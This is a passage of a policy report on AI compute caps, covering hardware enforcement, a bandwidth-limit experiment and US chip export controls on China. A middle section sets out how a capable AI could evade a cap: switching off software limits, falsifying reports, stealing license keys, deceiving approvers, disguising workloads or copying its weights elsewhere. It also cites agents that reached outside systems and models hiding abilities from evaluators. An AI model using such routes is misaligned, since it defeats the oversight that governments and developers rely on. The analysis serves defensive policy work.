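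Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of a training run spread over many sites, but warns that a competent adversary might disguise them. Low-communication training methods reduce the amount of traffic to detect.

Whistleblowing may become more effective as the number of sites grows, because each site needs space, power and usually somebody to maintain it. Suppose any one hidden site has a 2 percent chance of exposure. If the chances are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of 100 sites is exposed (1 − 0.98^100). In practice the chances would not be independent, since the same supplier or cover story might protect all the sites. Investigators who found one site would also still have to work out what it was part of.

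Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on these methods, but this would come late for the techniques that Google and others have already published. It would also burden legitimate users, because the same techniques let companies use older chips and keep working when equipment breaks down. Kryś and colleagues note that the techniques could also let owners of private data, such as car telemetry, contribute to a model without handing the data over.

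None of these methods reduces the compute that a capable model requires. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training only changes how developers can use compute, and the experiments with eight copies suggest that developers need somewhat more of it. Epoch AI's estimate implies that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP across eight sites would be about as good as one trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP in a single data center. A cap that everyone obeyed would therefore limit a spread-out run at least as strictly as a centralized one. Spreading a run does make a breach harder to detect, especially when the cap is low, because less hardware is then needed to break it.

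## Whether hardware enforcement keeps the limit independent of the AI

Several drafters of compute caps want to build the limit into the chips or the connections between them, because inspectors may miss a hidden training run. Most of the proposed mechanisms rely at some point on software, secret keys or staff, and a capable AI system might compromise any of these. A purely physical restriction, such as leaving out a cable between chips, seems to be beyond the AI's reach because a model's output can't replace the cable.

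### Five ways to enforce a limit

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as operation counters and off-switches inside chips, were the least developed. The table lists five approaches that recur in proposals for a cap.

| Mechanism | What it measures | What it blocks | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered license | Operations or time used on each chip | Further work once the allowance runs out | Proposed; related commercial products exist |
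| List of permitted connections | Which chips exchange data | Clusters above a set size | Proposed |
| Bandwidth limit | Data passing between groups of chips | Training one model across many groups | Prototyped on small clusters |
| Location check | The greatest possible distance from a known server | Nothing directly, but it can expose moved chips | Demonstrated on H100s; Nvidia has a tracking tool in use |
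| Inspection | Chips, cables and records on site | Whatever inspectors have the power to stop | In use for export controls |

A metered license works like credit on a prepaid phone. The chip generates a random number, a licensing authority signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before topping up its allowance. Work on the chip uses up the allowance, and at zero the chip stops or slows down. The random number is different each time, so nobody can reuse an old license. Ansari describes a version from the research institute RAND in which an expired license would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already uses a similar technique to sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

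Designers disagree about where on the chip to put the check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security circuits, each controlling some logic that the chip needs. Each circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, according to Ansari, so 10,000 of them would add less than 1 percent to an H100's transistor count. The circuits are exposed across the chip's surface, but an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but fails completely if one attack succeeds. The cheapest option is to reuse the operation counters already in the H100, but engineers built those for debugging, and firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) can access them.

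In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that current chips already contain the hardware for a first version of his scheme. That may be true of firmware licenses, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat them at a single point. Sturdier designs will take longer. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the feature. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would before then take less than 10^24 FLOP, so a cap at that level would no longer prevent it.

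No US law requires such licenses, though Congressman Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make advanced chips verify a license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

A meter counts operations without showing what they were for. At their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. A 30-day license to run those chips for ordinary commercial service would therefore allow enough operations for about 25 training runs, each at a cap of 10^24 FLOP. To enforce a limit on each run, governments also need a way to tell training from inference.

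Restricting the connections between chips could help with that. Each chip could carry a list of the chips it may exchange data with, and its hardware would block all others, which would cap the group's size. A looser version allows fast links inside a fixed group and only slow ones outside it. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed groups in their plan, but concede that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that involve hardware changes, are not ready for deployment. Ansari considers limits built into the chips speculative, and limits in the surrounding equipment feasible in the near term.

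The slow links would have to be much slower than 1 GB/s (a billion bytes per second), a proposed limit that Ansari mentions and that came out of a US Commerce Department request for comment. Charles and colleagues estimate that developers could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over links of about half that speed if copies of the model exchanged updates only every 100 steps.

Location checks help governments find chips that have left the places where other limits apply, but they do not themselves limit computation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a signal, or ping, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The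 AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's CSET, considers pings backed by physical inspections the most feasible approach, but warns of significant shortcomings that had received too little attention.

Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool covered more than 100,000 processors. That is about one in 200 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite as the world total. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where exported chips are. It was not yet law in early December, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to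 the annual defense bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*.

Inspection needs no new technology. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that US authorities opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, in 2025 after an on-site check of its chips' end use. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. But inspectors have to arrive with little warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, notes that the bill's March 2026 text allows for "periodic" audits, and that owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment first.

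For a treaty, Koopmanschap and Barten describe a much stricter regime. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-proof cameras would monitor the chips, and instruments would measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors would also rerun declared workloads to check that the results matched. If doubts remained, they could cut power to the whole site from one point. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to keep monitored chips within the rules even if the cap falls, although costs would rise. They think enforcement would fail first because of hidden chips.

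### A test of bandwidth limits

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (July 2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether a bandwidth limit could block training but still allow inference. Scher, of MIRI, supervised the project. The test used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s, an older Nvidia data-center chip. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the servers, and a small program on each recorded the traffic between them.

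The training runs fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller one, across both nodes. In the inference runs, other models wrote text and generated images and short videos.

Training needs so much traffic because the nodes have to pool their adjustments to the weights at every step. These adjustments, called gradients, contain one number per parameter. In this experiment the nodes also had to fetch parts of the model from each other, because neither stored all of it. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so a node that holds a complete model needs no information from the others and only has to receive questions and send back answers.

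Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimated the difference in data traffic between training and serving a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, at two bytes per number, each node would send 1.34 terabytes of gradients per step and receive the same amount. With one step every 10 seconds, that is about 270 GB/s. A node of 72 chips serving the same model might produce 10,000 tokens per second on each chip. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 MB/s, almost 200,000 times less than in training.

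The measurements on the small cluster showed a similar gap.

| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 GB/s in one comparison, 2 to 3 GB/s in other runs |
| Training with rare exchanges (DiLoCo) | No traffic most of the time, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s on average |

For this setup, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s, which could either trigger an alert or physically restrict the connection. That is about an eighth of the home upload speed Epoch AI assumed in its study of training over the internet.

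To imitate a cheater, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo and let the nodes exchange updates only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The run still triggered the alert, because each exchange caused a spike more than a hundred times the limit.

A physical restriction would have worked less well against this run than the alert did. At 1 MB/s, 10 terabytes would take almost four months to send, but 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. For the model with 671 billion parameters, a single exchange would take over two weeks at that speed, while computing 500 steps would take less than an hour and a half. If developers could compress the updates a hundredfold without harming the model, each exchange would take under four hours, and the whole run would take about 3.7 times as long as it would without the limit. The prototype's second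 alert, triggered by 2 gigabytes in an hour, would catch a run that sent continuously at 1 MB/s. To avoid both alerts, a developer would have to send more slowly than that.

The size of each group matters as much as the speed between groups. A group of 72 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in a little over five months, and no limit on its outside connections would prevent that. Groups also need different limits, since inference traffic alone would exceed 1 MB/s in a busy 72-chip group.

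Sarbakysh and Moskvin are confident in the general result but list many weaknesses. They tested small models on four chips, which poorly represent a production cluster, and the links inside each node were about 20 times slower than those in a good node. They tried only one simple method of evasion. Reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, might fit under the limit, as might methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded 1 MB/s, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions or check each model on a trusted server first.

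The most serious weakness is that the monitoring program ran on the owner's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and say an average developer could hide violations from it. They mention that another group, Amodo, has prototyped a bandwidth limiter on separate network processors. So by late 2026 there was good evidence that ordinary pre-training and inference produce distinguishable traffic, but much less evidence that a limit would hold against an owner or AI system trying to get around it.

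### What an AI system would have to defeat

An AI system might have aims that its developers did not intend and that more computation would help it achieve. Software cannot add a seventeenth chip to a 16-chip cluster or a fast cable between two groups of chips, so the system would have to get a person to install the equipment, which an inspector could then find. Better algorithms would still let the system do more with the same chips, and it might find connections that the designers had overlooked. For example, the monitor in the bandwidth test did not cover the separate networks that engineers use to manage servers.

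A limit that runs as software on the same server as the AI gives much less protection than hardware enforcement, because an AI with administrator access could switch it off or falsify its reports. Moving the software to a separate device helps, as long as the AI cannot log in to that device or alter its updates. If engineers use AI systems to write or review the firmware, those systems have another way to tamper with the limit.

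Expiring licenses are safer than a remote shutdown command because an AI can defeat a shutdown command by blocking it, whereas blocking license renewals would stop its own chips. To keep running, it would have to obtain valid signatures by stealing the signing key, breaking into the approval system or deceiving the people who approve renewals. The chips in these designs contain only a public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them, so taking a chip apart would not reveal how to issue licenses.

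Location checks are weaker in this respect because they rely on a secret key stored on the chip to prove its identity. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that somebody with physical access could extract the key and have another computer near the server reply in the chip's place. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

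Inspectors are harder for an AI to interfere with than software, but they also rely on records and instruments. Ansari reports that programs trained to recognize AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic were right 95 percent of the time in cooperative settings. Nobody had systematically tested them against disguised workloads. An AI that controls its own workload could try to disguise it, so this monitoring depends on the AI's behavior, just as an evaluation does.

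None of these limits would restrict an AI that gets access to other hardware, because a cap applies to chips and the same model can run on many different chips. In 2026, leading developers disclosed that AI agents had reached real outside computer systems they were not supposed to touch. These cases make it unsafe to assume that a capable system will use only the hardware its developer assigned to it. They do not show that an AI could defeat a limit built into a chip, because the boundaries those agents got past were in software.

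Slow connections would make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. A one-terabyte model would take 11 or 12 days to copy at 1 MB/s, and more than three years at the 10 kB/s typical of text generation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to help protect model weights from theft. But an agent may not need to move its weights, because it could use stolen accounts or rented servers to run other models.

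How much uncapped hardware an AI could find outside its own cluster depends on who is under the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to particular companies. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. If the cap applied to a single developer, almost all of these chips would be outside it. If it applied to everyone, an AI that left its cluster would mostly find other capped clusters, but it could still use small unmonitored ones, some of which could run even a very large open-weight model.

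### Which failures a cap shares with other safeguards

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they could fail, to see how much the failures overlap. The table below similarly compares compute caps with safeguards that depend on a model's behavior.

| Cause of failure | Alignment training, evaluations and monitoring | Cap enforced by missing chips or cables | Cap enforced by software and staff |
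|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well only when observed | All can fail | Not affected | Affected if enforcement relies on its reports or conduct |
| Developers underestimate what models can do | Tests miss the danger | The cap may be too high | The cap may be too high |
| The AI breaks into its developer's systems | Monitoring and test results become unreliable | Not affected | Can fail |
| The AI uses outside hardware | Monitoring may lose track of it | Fails for work done there | Fails for work done there |
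| Algorithms improve | Tests can still detect new abilities | Becomes less effective | Becomes less effective |
| A developer hides chips | The developer can skip all of them | Fails | Fails |
| Governments or companies relax the rules | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

Deception during testing is the clearest case in which a cap can hold when other safeguards fail. A model that hides its abilities from evaluators cannot perform any more operations as a result. Caps are meant to address this common-mode failure, and a physical cap does so best.

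Deception can still lead governments to set the cap too high. A break-in can also defeat both a software-run cap and the monitoring meant to detect the break-in, especially if one company runs both on the same network with the same administrators. A government could reduce this risk by keeping the licensing system on separate machines with separate staff.

In the first section's illustration, 2 percent of dangerous models can deceive every behavioral safeguard. Suppose a cap on running hardware would keep half of those models from doing serious harm as long as it held. The share that causes serious harm would then fall to 1 percent. If models this capable could also defeat the cap 30 percent of the time, the share would be 1.3 percent. If they could always defeat it, the share would stay at 2 percent, so the cap would add no protection in the cases it was meant for.

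Behavioral safeguards can also help when a cap fails. If a new training method makes a small model dangerous, the operation count will not reveal it, but an evaluation might, provided the model isn't hiding its abilities. Developers who relaxed their evaluations because of a cap would lose this protection. They would also have little protection against harms that take few operations, such as providing instructions for making a pathogen.

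### Privacy, cost and control

Critics worry that monitoring chips will mean monitoring their users. Some mechanisms reveal very little. Transformer points out that a ping does not show a chip's exact location or expose the data it processes. A bandwidth limiter needs to measure only the amount of traffic and could work on encrypted data, although Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that traffic patterns might reveal something about the model. Network taps are more intrusive, because they typically record what goes into and out of a model so that inspectors can rerun the work.

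Aguirre replies in Keep the Future Human that only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, and they could publish the monitoring software to prove that it records nothing else. He also accepts that as chips get faster, the rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually to single chips. His reply is therefore convincing for a high cap, but much less convincing for a cap that has fallen for several years.

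The simpler mechanisms take little labor or money. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could deploy a basic bandwidth monitor in a couple of person-weeks. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that software-based location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, though CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The US semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

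Stronger enforcement would cost far more. On-chip licenses require new chip designs, and owners would have to replace millions of existing chips or keep them under labor-intensive inspection. A chip might run slower if all its data had to pass through a guard processor, but Ansari found no published estimate of the slowdown.

Licenses also give whoever can withhold them the power to shut down data centers in another country. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling and expects many governments to find it unacceptable. Nvidia has campaigned against tracking laws with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the bill of that name reply that its text cannot be read to require a kill switch. This is a good answer for location checks, but not for expiring licenses, which are meant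 to stop the chip.

Several governments could share the power by jointly approving each license. If approval had to be unanimous, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing, and if a majority were enough, the majority could shut down the other governments' chips. Nobody has built a prototype of such a system or worked out what should happen when one government fails to respond. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* argues that any tracking feature would become a security weakness for attackers to exploit. A licensing system would be an even more attractive target, since an attacker who disabled it could stop a large share of the world's AI computing. Longer licenses would leave more time to repair the system, but would also let a misbehaving AI run longer before its chips stopped.

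The hardest opponent is probably a state that wants to remove the limits from its own chips, because it has physical access, laboratories and plenty of time. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors. Some proposed chips would erase their secrets or destroy their own fuses when somebody opened the enclosure, but Ansari doubts that any design can be completely tamper-proof. Ansari recommends aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. Inspectors could then take apart a sample of chips to look for changes.

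This approach works only where inspectors can examine the chips, which rules out secret sites. Koopmanschap and Barten would therefore track every new chip from the factory onward. They consider this practical because a single company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and only three produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Tracking new chips would still miss any that a state had already hidden. Removing the limits on those chips would be a human decision, but any AI system that later ran on them would be free of the cap.

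## What US chip controls on China show about compute limits in practice

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit how much AI computing power Chinese companies can get. No country has come closer to testing a compute cap, but the controls differ from one in several ways. They restrict the supply of chips to one country and set no maximum for any training run. Chinese companies also get around them by smuggling chips and renting data centers abroad. And developers elsewhere keep building stronger models, which Chinese developers can study and copy.

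### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. The rule restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule's aim was to hold back China's military modernization and surveillance.

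At first, the rule covered a data-center chip only if it computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell China the H800, which computed as fast as an H100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains, and added a limit on performance density, which is speed relative to chip area. BIS meant this limit to stop buyers from replacing one banned chip with several smaller ones. It also extended the controls to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

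BIS tightened controls on China's own chip production in December 2024 (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The rule would have required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

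In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers for use in the United States, so the ceiling rises when those customers buy more. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that by May 2026 BIS had to clarify that Chinese-owned firms abroad still needed licenses.

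Throughout this period, Chinese companies could apparently rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. The 2023 rule restricted exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting out a chip's computing time counted. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

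### The rule on rented compute

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted this kind of rental since November 19, 2026. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside China if it knows that the center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau, or countries under a US arms embargo.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H100s.

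The limit also applies to chips that a data center already has. An operator needs a license to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, and operators already doing so have 90 days to get one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a Chinese company cannot avoid the limit by having a customer of the data center train a model on its behalf. If a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

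Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, is exempt. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless the recipient is American-owned. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

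The limit is a licensing threshold. Crossing it is legal with a license, which BIS grants or denies case by case, so it becomes a cap only for companies whose suppliers or data centers fail to get one.

### What 758 H100s can train

According to its text, the rule keeps the restricted companies from using chips at a scale that can train or run advanced models. But the limit is high enough that they could still train or run some of them. The table shows how long a cluster at the limit would take to complete training runs of different sizes. The first estimate uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions, and the second uses the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with DeepSeek-V3, based on the 2.79 million chip-hours the company reported.

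| Training compute | Time at half of 8-bit peak speed | Time at DeepSeek-V3's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 15 days | 51 days |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 46 days | 5 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 months | 17 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 years | 14 years |

Without a license, a Chinese company could rent enough computing power to exceed the strictest proposed training cap in less than two months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take too long to be practical with the same computing power. The licensing rule is better at keeping Chinese developers away from the largest training runs than at limiting dangerous capability.

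A company could also try to rent from several data centers, each below the limit. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that digital links that share resources and balance workloads are enough to link them. Training one model across the sites would probably meet that definition. But each provider would see only its own part of the run, a problem Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring.

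### Enforcement so far

The first prominent action after the rule came on November 23, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, the Singapore company already under criminal investigation, to its trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The department also listed six related entities (Pereira, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). Malaysia then told its data center operators not to host or serve any of the seven (The Straits Times, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The listing concerned the alleged diversion of chips, a problem that predates the new limit on rentals.

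The rule may already have discouraged some business. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, cites reports that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to Chinese customers. But operators that already rented to Chinese companies had until February 17, 2027 to get a license, so in early December 2026 it was too soon to measure the rule's effect on them.

The rule's effect depends heavily on how BIS interprets the exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest data center sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. The same chips could be used to recommend videos or train a language model, so someone has to check how they are being used. The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify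 this.

The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). Before the new rule came out, a trade lawyer quoted in Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called it "widely acknowledged" that the department could not regulate remote access. BIS, which has to enforce the new rule, also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it (BIS, 2026).

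### How much compute Chinese developers have

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their AI compute abroad in November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it puts the share at about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 3.6 million. The newsletter calls these figures "illustrative, not gospel". In April, it had put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third.

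The Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite are much lower, at 1.1 million chips in China, or about 5 percent of the world total. One estimate counts chips while the other measures processing speed, and a count of chips in China leaves out those rented in Malaysia. Smuggled chips are also easy to miss. China's share of the world's AI compute is therefore known only roughly, which makes it hard to say how tight the controls have been.

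There is better evidence that the controls restricted supply. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s, a successor to the H100, for their own data centers in Southeast Asia. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The chips would have roughly doubled the pool of compute that Chinese companies rented abroad, so these companies evidently wanted much more compute than they could get.

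### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models match the performance of the best models overall after a lag of about 4 months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the category includes models from any country. AISI tested two Chinese models on its cyber tasks and found them 4 to 7 months behind the leading models.

Both estimates depend on which tests are used. If a developer has tuned its model to public benchmarks, a broad average of scores will make the lag look too short. AISI's tasks are narrower, and AISI also found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, so the measured lag could change with how much computation each model is allowed to use.

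A simple calculation shows what lags of this size would mean if compute were the only difference. Suppose both groups use the same methods, the leaders have r times as much compute, and effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year. Then the lag in years is

lag = ln r / ln g

Epoch AI finds that training compute at the frontier grows about 5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold (g = 15). A 4-month lag then corresponds to 2.5 times less compute, and a 7-month lag to about 5 times less. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be only 10 months behind.

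Chinese developers may have a larger compute disadvantage than these lags imply, because they can also learn from the leaders' published methods and copy the outputs of the leaders' models, so a small lag is weak evidence that they have nearly as much compute.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, a little over two years after the first controls. It reported training the model on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slower connections that exporters could legally sell to China until late 2023. The controls therefore did not prevent the training run, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek rented the same cluster abroad today, the provider would need a license because the cluster is 2.7 times the new limit.

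DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests it ran, with about a twelfth of the training compute. Meta had released its model five months earlier, after training it with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who had capped training at 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 to keep out models as capable as Meta's would not have stopped DeepSeek-V3 later that year.

DeepSeek chose the tests, so the comparison may favor its model. The compute figure covers only the final training run and, as DeepSeek stated, leaves out earlier research and experiments. The company could also draw on several years of other developers' published work. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 is a second case, after Chinchilla, in which better methods would have defeated a limit based on an existing model's compute.

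The case also tests limiting connections between chips instead of operations. The H800's links were slower than an H100's but still fast enough for DeepSeek's engineers to design their training around them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s between groups of chips, which is many thousands of times stricter, so the failure of the H800 limit is little evidence of whether theirs would work.

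### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 could be a more recent test, but how it was trained is disputed. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had distilled American models to train K3 and had used Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware. Policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk told the Hindustan Times that the machines were GB300s, which contain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. He cited the White House as his source, so his account does not independently confirm the allegation.

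Some technical evidence also suggests that Chinese developers used restricted hardware. ChinaTalk describes an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. These companies could get such chips only by renting or smuggling them. Even if the analysis is right, it does not show that K3 was trained in Thailand, or how much the model gained from distillation.

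Tom's Hardware's report on the allegation contains no reply from Moonshot. China has rejected distillation accusations against its companies in general. Fedasiuk told the Hindustan Times that Beijing also denies that its developers depend on foreign compute. The servers' location would not prove smuggling, because renting them may have been legal under BIS's earlier advice.

If both allegations are true, Moonshot had access to the restricted chips and to stronger models it could copy, so K3 is very weak evidence of what a developer can do under a compute limit. If both are false, K3 would be good evidence that the compute legally available in China is enough to get close to the frontier. Checking the allegations would require records of where Moonshot trained the model, for how long and on what data.

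### Did the controls work?

The applications for 1.12 million H200s suggest that Chinese companies would have had far more compute without the controls, and they might have caught up completely or taken the lead. Critics who think the controls failed can point to DeepSeek-V3 and the short lags, though the lags don't show what would have happened without controls. Critics can also cite American officials such as John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, who says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting loopholes in the controls "for years".

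Supporters argue that the controls delayed Chinese developers by months. ChinaTalk forecasts how much later Chinese developers will reach a given level of compute because of the November rule. Each additional 10 percent of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. If BIS stopped half of the rented compute, the delay would be roughly five or six months. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute because Chinese developers can copy stronger models.

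The measured lag can't be read as the delay the controls caused, either, because Chinese developers might have trailed American ones anyway, for instance because they had less money or started later. To separate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how the lag would have developed without them, and there is no comparable country without the controls from which to estimate that.

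A third view is that so much compute leaked that the controls did not test compute limits at all. This is largely right about capability, since a developer who rents the best chips abroad is not working under the limit. It is less convincing about enforcement, because the leaks are evidence of how hard a limit is to enforce. The United States restricted sales in 2022 but took four years to restrict rentals, even though rentals gave Chinese companies the same computing power. Under a compute cap, companies would also look for whatever form of access the rules had left out, and the government would have to extend the rules to cover it.

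The second reading seems the most plausible, with a delay of months rather than years. The evidence is mostly indirect: Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get, they went to considerable trouble to rent them, and more compute helps in building capable models. This evidence isn't enough to estimate the length of the delay reliably.

### Staying ahead and setting a ceiling

Export controls are meant to keep one country behind another. In the lag formula, if the leaders always have 5 times as much compute, the others stay about 7 months behind. But with g at 15, both groups' effective compute still grows 15-fold every year, or more than 3,000-fold in three years. The controls could therefore keep China behind as intended while Chinese models still passed every level of capability that a cap is meant to prevent.

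A compute cap would have to stop growth in compute for everyone, which the US chip controls never attempted. They set no limit on the size of training runs, and Chinese companies kept adding chips at home and abroad. The record therefore cannot show whether capability would level off under a fixed ceiling, or how soon better algorithms would make a dangerous capability achievable within it.

The speed at which Chinese developers caught up may also overstate how quickly capability would rise in the later years of a worldwide cap. They had newer American models to learn from each year, and a cap that bound everyone would end that supply. Their experience is still a reasonable guide to the first few years of a cap.

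Enforcement would also differ from that of the chip controls, because companies could not escape a cap by renting compute abroad if it applied in Malaysia and the United States as well as in China. But if the agreement's definitions had the same gaps, companies could get around it in similar ways, and inspectors enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to find much smaller clusters than the ones in Johor. Governments would also have to lower the cap every year to keep pace with better algorithms. That would require steadier politics than in the United States between 2022 and 2026, when the government tightened its chip controls, abandoned one set of rules, loosened another and then tightened the controls again.
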